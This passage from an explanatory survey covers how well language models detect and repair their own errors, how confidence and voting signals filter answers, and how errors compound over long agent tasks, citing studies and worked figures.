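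On 234 such formulas, revision helped all five models. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The published breakdown implies recovery rates between 50% and 100% and harm rates between zero and about 6%. These rates are much better than most of those from general questions, and they support the exception that Kamoi and colleagues had made two years earlier. Gemini 3 Pro changed none of its roughly 227 right answers to wrong ones, but that doesn't guarantee that revision is harmless, because the result is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 1.3%.

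Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They had two other models rate how easy each task's answers are to check, and tasks rated easier to check tended to have larger average gains from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Scores rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and by 10.1 on counting objects. They fell by 4.3 on recommending films, where there is no clear test of a right answer.

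Part of these gains may again come from late reasoning. For the open-ended tasks in this collection, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt told it to go straight to the reasoning and then the answer. The researchers designed the second prompt to give no new information about the task, but it encouraged reasoning more than the first did. DeepSeek V3.1's score on these tasks rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of checking from that of longer reasoning.

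In the same study, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 11.0% to 13.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge. The model corrected 22 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. Since it kept only 5 right answers, it was hardly recognizing which ones were correct, and it may simply have been guessing a second time. The study did not compare revision with simply asking the questions again, which could settle this.

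## How well models detect their own mistakes

Revision works best when a model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently could not, since it replaced 17 of its 22 right answers on the expert questions. Correcting a mistake involves detection (noticing that an answer contains an error), location (finding the step where it occurs) and repair (producing a right answer instead). A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

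### Noticing, locating and repairing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For each wrong solution collected from three older models, Li made separate requests to judge whether it was correct, to correct it, and to correct it with a hint about the error's location.

| Model | First accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired without hint | Repaired with hint |
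|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. A request to revise makes the model work through the problem again, and the second attempt may be correct even if the model detected no error in the first. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

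A model can find the sentence where an error would be and still fail to tell whether that sentence is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to call both notes faulty. In these failed pairs, on one test set, the models cited the sentence that contained the error 69% of the time, against 12.6% for random choice. But in 38% of the pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes and judged both versions wrong.

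Li's main claim is that stronger models' errors are harder to correct. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models and repaired the smallest share of its errors. But it made only 30 errors and repaired 5, which is too little data to establish the claim. Three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. Li suggests that strong models make few arithmetic slips, so a larger share of their remaining errors come from misreading a problem or reasoning badly about it. The evidence about types of error is weaker still, because each model classified its own mistakes.

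Two of Li's three models did worse when given hints about an error's location, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8. Li writes that the hints hurt all three. The hints were the models' own guesses, which could be wrong. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Gladys Tyen and colleagues that models can repair an error when someone tells them where it is, but cannot find it themselves. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models looked for the first faulty step in their own reasoning, and in 58.3% of cases they chose a later step than stronger models did. A model that restarts from a step that is too late keeps the original mistake in its working. The stronger models are an imperfect standard, since all three agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time.

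Agents that work by typing commands into a computer can test their results as well as reread them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten such agents checked their finished work 99.5% of the time. When a check signaled an error, the signal was right in 92.7% of cases. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong results, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they caught. These figures imply that the agents corrected about three in ten wrong results.

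Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, argues that failure to detect errors is the main limit on self-correction. Four open models stated their confidence after each step of a mathematics solution. At the first wrong step of 2,017 failed solutions, average stated confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Inserting a confidence of 10% at that step instead of 95% raised the share of errors the models corrected by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, so they could act on doubt that they did not express themselves. Even with an added instruction to rethink, however, the models corrected at most 38.5% of the errors, and in ordinary use nobody knows at which step to insert the low confidence.

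### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it does not use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. Markers in a chat model's input show which passages come from the user and which from the model. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there.

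Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 solutions with genuine errors from language models. The measure compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own text ÷ success rate with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when errors are in its own text instead of a user's. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it corrected 80% of the errors in a user's text and 28.4% of those in its own. Commercial models newer than most of the 14 also had blind spots. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they came from the user, but 42.7% when they appeared in its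 own reply.

Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly higher than its accuracy with reasoning on. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors. Models trained for long reasoning had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training data. In five widely used sets of training conversations, at least three quarters of the examples contain no correcting word such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

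Tsui acknowledges that these figures do not show how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Most of the errors did not come from the tested model, and many were errors it would not have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. Every test item also contained an error, so the gain from "Wait" does not show how often the word makes a model abandon a right answer. The similar prompt "Are you sure?" made Llama-3.1-8B overturn more than half of its right answers.

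In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues tested models whose reasoning contained a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They asked each model to audit its work, and in some runs they also repeated the statement, labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. With the most effective label, models explicitly rejected the statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often than without the repetition in ten of twelve pairings of a model with a type of problem. The other two showed no statistically significant change. Each pairing had only 30 problems, and the most effective label varied. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it was repeated as a memory entry and 3.3% of the time when it was repeated as a tool's output.

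Tsui scored final answers, but Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the model identified the false statement and rejected it. Relabeling did not raise the accuracy of final answers, because the models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. A model that fails to flag an error may therefore still answer correctly while leaving a false statement in its reasoning.

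### Confidence as a warning signal

A system can withhold likely mistakes without identifying what is wrong with them if it has a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers. The most direct way to get such a score is to ask the model how sure it is. However, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on Apple devices and found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

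Another signal, which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022, is called P(True). The software shows the model a question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two possible next tokens:

P(True) = probability of "True" ÷ (probability of "True" + probability of "False")

This can reveal doubt that the written verdict hides, since a model writes "True" under greedy decoding whether its probability is 51% or 99%.

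Phalod (May 2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small models and compared P(True) with a signal that takes less compute, the probability the model originally gave its answer. The main score is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.555 with the original probability and 0.886 with P(True). On TruthfulQA, which is full of popular misconceptions, its score rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama's score there fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so with P(True) its wrong answers usually got more confidence than its right ones. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 with one wording of the request and 0.620 with another.

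The signal that requires no extra computation is adjusted for answer length in these comparisons. Without that adjustment, it often beat P(True) on TruthfulQA. The results fit the idea that rechecking an answer helps with slips more than with false beliefs, although Phalod cautions that two test sets cannot isolate the cause.

Agreement across samples is the third common signal. The software runs the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. In the test of the Apple model, agreement across five samples beat the best signal from a single answer by 0.194 on trivia questions and by 0.108 on school mathematics, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. It requires several times as much computation, but no signal that required less worked on both tasks. A classifier given only the visible features of the answers could not distinguish confident right answers from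 confident wrong ones.

### Why a consistent error looks like knowledge

Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, September 2026) trained ten small open models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models gave their confidence before answering. Without training, their confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

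The researchers then examined what the trained confidence was measuring. They compared it with accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gives to the right option, and with a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

output consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

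On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). On medical topics it had not trained on, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Across the five question sets, confidence followed consistency more closely the further the questions were from the training data. The models had learned how accurate they were on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones their confidence reflected how consistently they gave the same answer.

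Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each. It assigns 97% probability to Paris as the capital of France and 97% to Sydney as the capital of Australia, with 1% for each other option. Output consistency is 0.88 for both questions, because the formula doesn't take into account which option is right. Accuracy is 97% for the first question and 1% for the second. Sampling five answers would not expose the error either, since all five would agree 86% of the time on each question.

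Yax and colleagues found that confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On the medical questions, confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although real accuracy was often close to zero. They argue that a model has access only to what it has learned, and that a false belief picked up in training can produce the same internal signal as a true one. If so, a model may be unable to detect some of its confident errors without outside information. They tested only small models that answered without reasoning first, so the experiment does not show how often longer reasoning would expose such errors.

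### The arithmetic of a filter

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a check passes 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and 760 of these pass. Of the 200 wrong answers, 60 pass. The system therefore accepts 820 answers, and 760 of them (92.7%) are right.

If an answer has to pass three such checks, the result depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. If they are independent, a right answer has an 85.7% chance (0.95³) of passing all three, and a wrong answer has a 2.7% chance (0.30³). If they always agree, the chances stay at 95% and 30%, the same as with one check.

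| Checks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | 0 |
| One | 760 | 60 | 92.7% | 40 |
| Three, independent | 686 | 5 | 99.2% | 114 |
| Three that always agree | 760 | 60 | 92.7% | 40 |
| Three with a shared blind spot | 686 | 40 | 94.4% | 114 |

The independent checks reduce wrong answers from 60 to 5 but also discard 114 of the 800 right answers, or 14%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to rejected answers. A person could review them, or the system could abstain. Abstaining is often better than giving a wrong answer about a drug dose, but it makes a homework helper less useful.

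The last row, where the checks share a blind spot, is probably the most realistic. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes a shared blind spot as a class of errors that a whole family of critics cannot detect. In the table, a fifth of the wrong answers are of this kind and always pass. Each check passes 12.5% of the others, so its overall pass rate for wrong answers is still 30%. Three checks leave about 40 wrong answers. Further checks cannot remove these, but they continue to discard right answers. After ten checks, 479 right answers and the same 40 wrong ones remain, so 92.3% of accepted answers are correct, slightly less than after a single check.

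When a checker rejects an answer, a system can also ask the model again until an answer passes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the expected improvement *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's original accuracy. In the single-check example, it is 12.7 percentage points. They tested 144 pairings of a model with a checker, and the formula predicted the measured gains better when they allowed ten attempts than three.

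However, the formula pools all questions, so it can mislead when errors are concentrated on a few. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, retrying until the check accepts an answer gives 92.7% accuracy. But if the model is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, and the check's verdict varies between attempts, a wrong answer will eventually pass on every question in the second group, leaving accuracy at 80%. For such a model, the check helps only if the system leaves a question unanswered after a rejection.

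### Difficult questions and convincing errors

In practice, how often a checker accepts answers depends on the questions and on who wrote the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems, the checkers rejected more right answers, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. This appears to be because a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a right answer if its own solution is wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

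The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how many errors the checking model missed. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Weaker models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to build a coherent argument on an early mistake. These results are better evidence than Li's 30 errors that strong models' mistakes are harder to handle, but they cover detection by other models as well as by the model that wrote the answer, and they do not measure repair.

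In the filter example, if the check rejected only 17% of wrong answers instead of 68%, the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 92.2% to 82.1%, about two points above the original 80%. A stronger checker does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o offered little advantage over a much smaller Qwen model when checking solutions from the strongest models, because neither helped much.

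### Whether models favor their own answers

A model might also judge its own answers more leniently than those of other models. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine test sets and found that checking one's own answers brought the smallest gains and checking answers from a different family of models the largest. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. The gains from self-checking were small partly because some models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, against 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which left fewer errors for a separate check to find.

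Earlier studies had reported that models acting as judges prefer their own text. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that could not solve a question may choose between two answers almost at random, and so sometimes pick its own wrong one. They repeated four earlier experiments, replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. On average, this substitution accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On open-ended instructions, however, Gemma-2-9B was still 22.9 points more likely to choose an inferior answer when it was its own.

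The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favored their own answers, 9 marked them down (including Claude Sonnet 4.5), and 3 showed no measurable bias. The type of task matters too. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on corrections that a program had confirmed were right. It found little or no evidence that a model was less willing to accept a correction to its own draft than a model that had not written the draft.

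Results are much worse for medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about scans and other medical images, then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even though nothing indicated which model had written it. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

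The model probably misses its mistake because it misreads the image the same way twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the first answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. Hiding who wrote the answer or starting a new conversation cannot remove this kind of mistake.

Checking worked better when the researchers asked a narrower question. They had the model identify a small visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then report that detail from the image without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the first check had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

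## Voting over repeated answers and long chains of steps

An agent that repairs software or processes an order makes many decisions in a row, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = p^n

The chance of completing a long task without a mistake is calculated the same way as pass^k, but over the steps of one task instead of repeated attempts at it. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

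The formula also gives the longest task that a model can finish with a chosen chance of success s, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025):

n = ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 100 |

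Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks trivial on an ordinary test. Sinha and colleagues therefore see compounding as a reason to keep improving models. The table is less encouraging for anyone who needs high reliability, because a task that must succeed 99% of the time can be only about 1/69 as long as one that may fail half the time.

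### The argument that long answers must fail

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue that language models have no future in their present form. In a March 2024 slide, he writes e for the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers (LeCun, 2024). An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, a problem he calls "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If e were 0.1%, about half of all 700-token answers, roughly a page of text each, would be wrong.

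Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists what it assumes: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Independence matters less than the other two assumptions. If e is the chance that a token ruins the answer, given that no earlier token has done so, then the per-token chances of success can be multiplied whether or not errors are independent. But the conclusion fails if e shrinks fast enough as the text grows, because the product then levels off above zero.

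Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that something like this happens because few tokens are decisive. Most tokens merely complete a phrase or a grammatical pattern, while a small number commit the text to a fact or a line of reasoning. With k decisive tokens among n, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − error rate of decisive tokens)^k × (1 − error rate of the others)^(n − k)

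If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can make it wrong, and each has a 1% error rate, the answer is correct 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens could make it wrong at the same error rate, it would almost never be correct.

The formula removes the exponential decline only if k grows more slowly than n, and there is little evidence that it does. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement showing that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share holds at every length, a text ten times as long has ten times as many decisive tokens, and accuracy still falls exponentially, though more slowly. They describe their paper as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula on one test.

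The reply based on repair is stronger. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. It uses the equation for repeated revision, but replaces the harm rate with the chance of leaving the track and the recovery rate with the chance of returning. If these chances are 1% and 20% per step, the chance of being on track settles at about 95%, however long the task lasts. The reply applies where only the final state matters, as with a program that must work in the end, but not where every step counts, as when an agent has already sent a payment to the wrong account. Miranda proposes to test which formula better describes language models that work with a proof checker, since they can retry after the checker rejects their work.

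### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Data on agents could show whether the chance of failure stays constant. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that agents face the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, like a radioactive atom with a half-life. Ord (2025) calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should then be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

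Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data in which the risk falls with task length for every model. Success rates would then be higher on very long tasks, and lower on short ones, than a constant risk implies. He also warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

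However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proves that such curves cannot show what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10% risk. Among very short tasks, each extra minute turns about 5.5% of successes into failures. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the safer half, so each extra minute turns only about 1% of them into failures. The risk per minute therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

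Zhao shows that repeated runs can help test whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed only if the agent gets through a first hour twice, while one run of a two-hour task requires it to get through a first hour and then a second. If the second hour is less risky, the two-hour run should succeed more often than the pair. In METR's first data release, the pair succeeded more often in the results for five leading models, which counts against a falling risk. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times for the tasks. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, which METR's data cannot test. Whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work therefore remains open.

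### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tracked models' error rates step by step in a controlled experiment. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

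Accuracy on individual turns also declined, so a constant p does not describe these models. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history and varied the share of earlier answers that were wrong. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but even they made more mistakes when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record of errors with more errors.

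Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models add many more numbers in one reply. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

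Asking the models to check themselves helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first when prompted to verify the previous total in every turn, but the extra text filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in) and accuracy then collapsed. With the same prompt, Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting older turns worked better because it removed past mistakes from the models' input, but this is possible only when the latest total contains everything needed for the next step.

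A follow-up from October 2026, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that one wrong value can persist through many steps. Serval had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning mode, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a running count, did a small addition and noted whether the record had appeared before. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one count in its history by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an outside program supplied the correct count before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

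Additional context can also create errors, moving them from one part of a task to another. Serval tried listing the earlier records before each new one, which reduced mistakes about duplicates but caused counting errors in all 20 runs. These results come from one small model.

Current models still do worse on longer tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (November 2026) built 105 tasks in which an agent works on real software through typed commands. Each task has several segments that build on one another, and a run ends at the first failed segment. None of the six models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed half of the tasks. A model can pass most segments and still score this low, because the chance of failure compounds. With six segments per task, a model that passes each segment 88% of the time would finish 46% of the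 tasks, and one that passes each segment 74% of the time would finish 16%.

The same paper explains why the number of operations is a poor measure of length. If an agent can write all its commands in advance, they amount to one decision. Length matters when the agent has to read each result before choosing the next command. Of the automatically generated tasks from earlier collections that a model could solve, 94% needed three or fewer rounds of reading and choosing.

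In *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026), which tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-step tasks were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. The decline was much smaller when the model worked through OpenAI's Codex software. Neither result shows whether the error rate per step rises or many small risks add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) proposes one cause of errors on long, repetitive tasks. A model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one, and the paper hypothesizes that this selection becomes imprecise when many of those tokens are similar.

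### Majority voting

If a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, a majority vote over its answers can correct them. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 and called it *self-consistency*. The model makes several attempts at a temperature above zero so that they differ, and only the final answers count as votes. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points without retraining.

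Voting makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. Suppose the attempts are independent and all the wrong ones give the same answer. If each attempt has an 80% chance of being right, a majority vote over nine attempts is right 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 27% of the time.

A test usually mixes both kinds of question. Take 70 questions on which a model is right 80% of the time and 30 on which it is right 40% of the time:

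| Votes per question | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.3% |
| 9 | 76.6% |
| 25 | 74.6% |
| Unlimited | 70.0% |

The first few votes remove many slips on the easier questions. Further votes mostly remove lucky correct answers on the harder ones. With unlimited votes, the system gives the same answer to each question every time, and it always gets 30 of the questions wrong. A user who judged the system by its consistency would prefer 25 votes to nine, although nine votes produce fewer errors.

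Whether voting picks the right answer depends largely on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the model is right 40% of the time and the other 60% is spread evenly over six different mistakes, the right answer is four times as likely as any other and wins if enough answers are sampled. Mistakes in math often lead to arbitrary numbers, so the wrong votes tend to be spread out. But on a yes/no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

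Voting also uses computation that could go into reasoning. On the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 answer several times per turn without reasoning, using about as many tokens in total as one answer with reasoning. Voting improved results marginally, far less than reasoning did.

### Voting at every step: MAKER

Voting on the result of a long task helps little if almost every attempt contains an error somewhere. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues therefore use voting at every step. Their system, MAKER, samples answers to one small step until an answer has k more votes than any other, then moves on to the next step.

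The chance that the right answer wins has a simple form if there is only one rival. Let p be the chance that a vote is right. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Exchanging right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the rival wins, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image,

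P(right answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about one in a billion per step. The chance of completing a million steps without error is then about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero.

Meyerson and colleagues state the formula for p above 0.5, but the derivation also holds below 0.5, where voting makes errors more likely. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer has probability 0.6, voting picks the wrong answer 77% of the time at k = 3 and 98% of the time at k = 10. High average accuracy across steps is therefore not enough, because if a single step in a million were like this, the chance of completing the whole task at k = 3 would drop from 99.9% to about 23%.

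The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At p = 0.999, going from a million steps to a billion raises k from 3 to 4 for a 90% chance of success. The cost depends far more on p:

| Chance that a vote is right | Lead needed for a 90% chance over a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

The researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, writing out the whole solution alone, failed beyond about six disks. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, with k = 3, and made every move correctly.

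Each request contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position, so the model never saw a long record of its own work. The software also discarded replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. Error rates were around 0.1% for short replies but about 10% once replies passed roughly 700 tokens, because the model had often become confused and was repeating the same reasoning.

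Discarding these replies mainly helped with errors that recur across votes on the same step. If every step had the same small error rate and all votes were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired faulty formatting, both votes were wrong far more often.

One step took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to shift disk 2, but many replies moved disk 13. These replies treated the bottom disk on one peg as the top one, which made an illegal move seem legal. They also gave different resulting positions, so the program counted them as separate candidates. Splitting the wrong votes can only have helped the right answer. If the faulty replies had been slightly more common and had all given the same position, the system would have accepted an illegal move.

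The result depends on several things the researchers supplied in advance. They gave the model a complete strategy, which leaves only one correct move at each point. They divided the task into single moves, and the answers were short lists of numbers that a program could compare exactly. They knew the right answer to every step, which let them measure p and choose k before the run. The format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so an ordinary program caught some errors without a vote.

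Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of conventional code can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan for a very long time, and the experiment is convincing on that point. It is much weaker evidence about writing a report or designing a product, where the steps are not known beforehand and two good answers rarely match word for word. In a small extension to multiplication, the system also used voting to choose how to divide the problem. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

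### Errors that recur across samples and models

Voting and cross-checking both rely on errors that differ. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined repeated answers to multiple-choice questions and found that wrong answers often followed patterns specific to the model, rather than spreading over all the options. These patterns also correlated between models.

Like review, voting helps more with reasoning errors than with gaps in knowledge. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which kind of error a question will produce. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes, which might help with mistakes that a particular wording triggers but would not supply a missing fact.

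The available measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how independent an opinion another company's model can give. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

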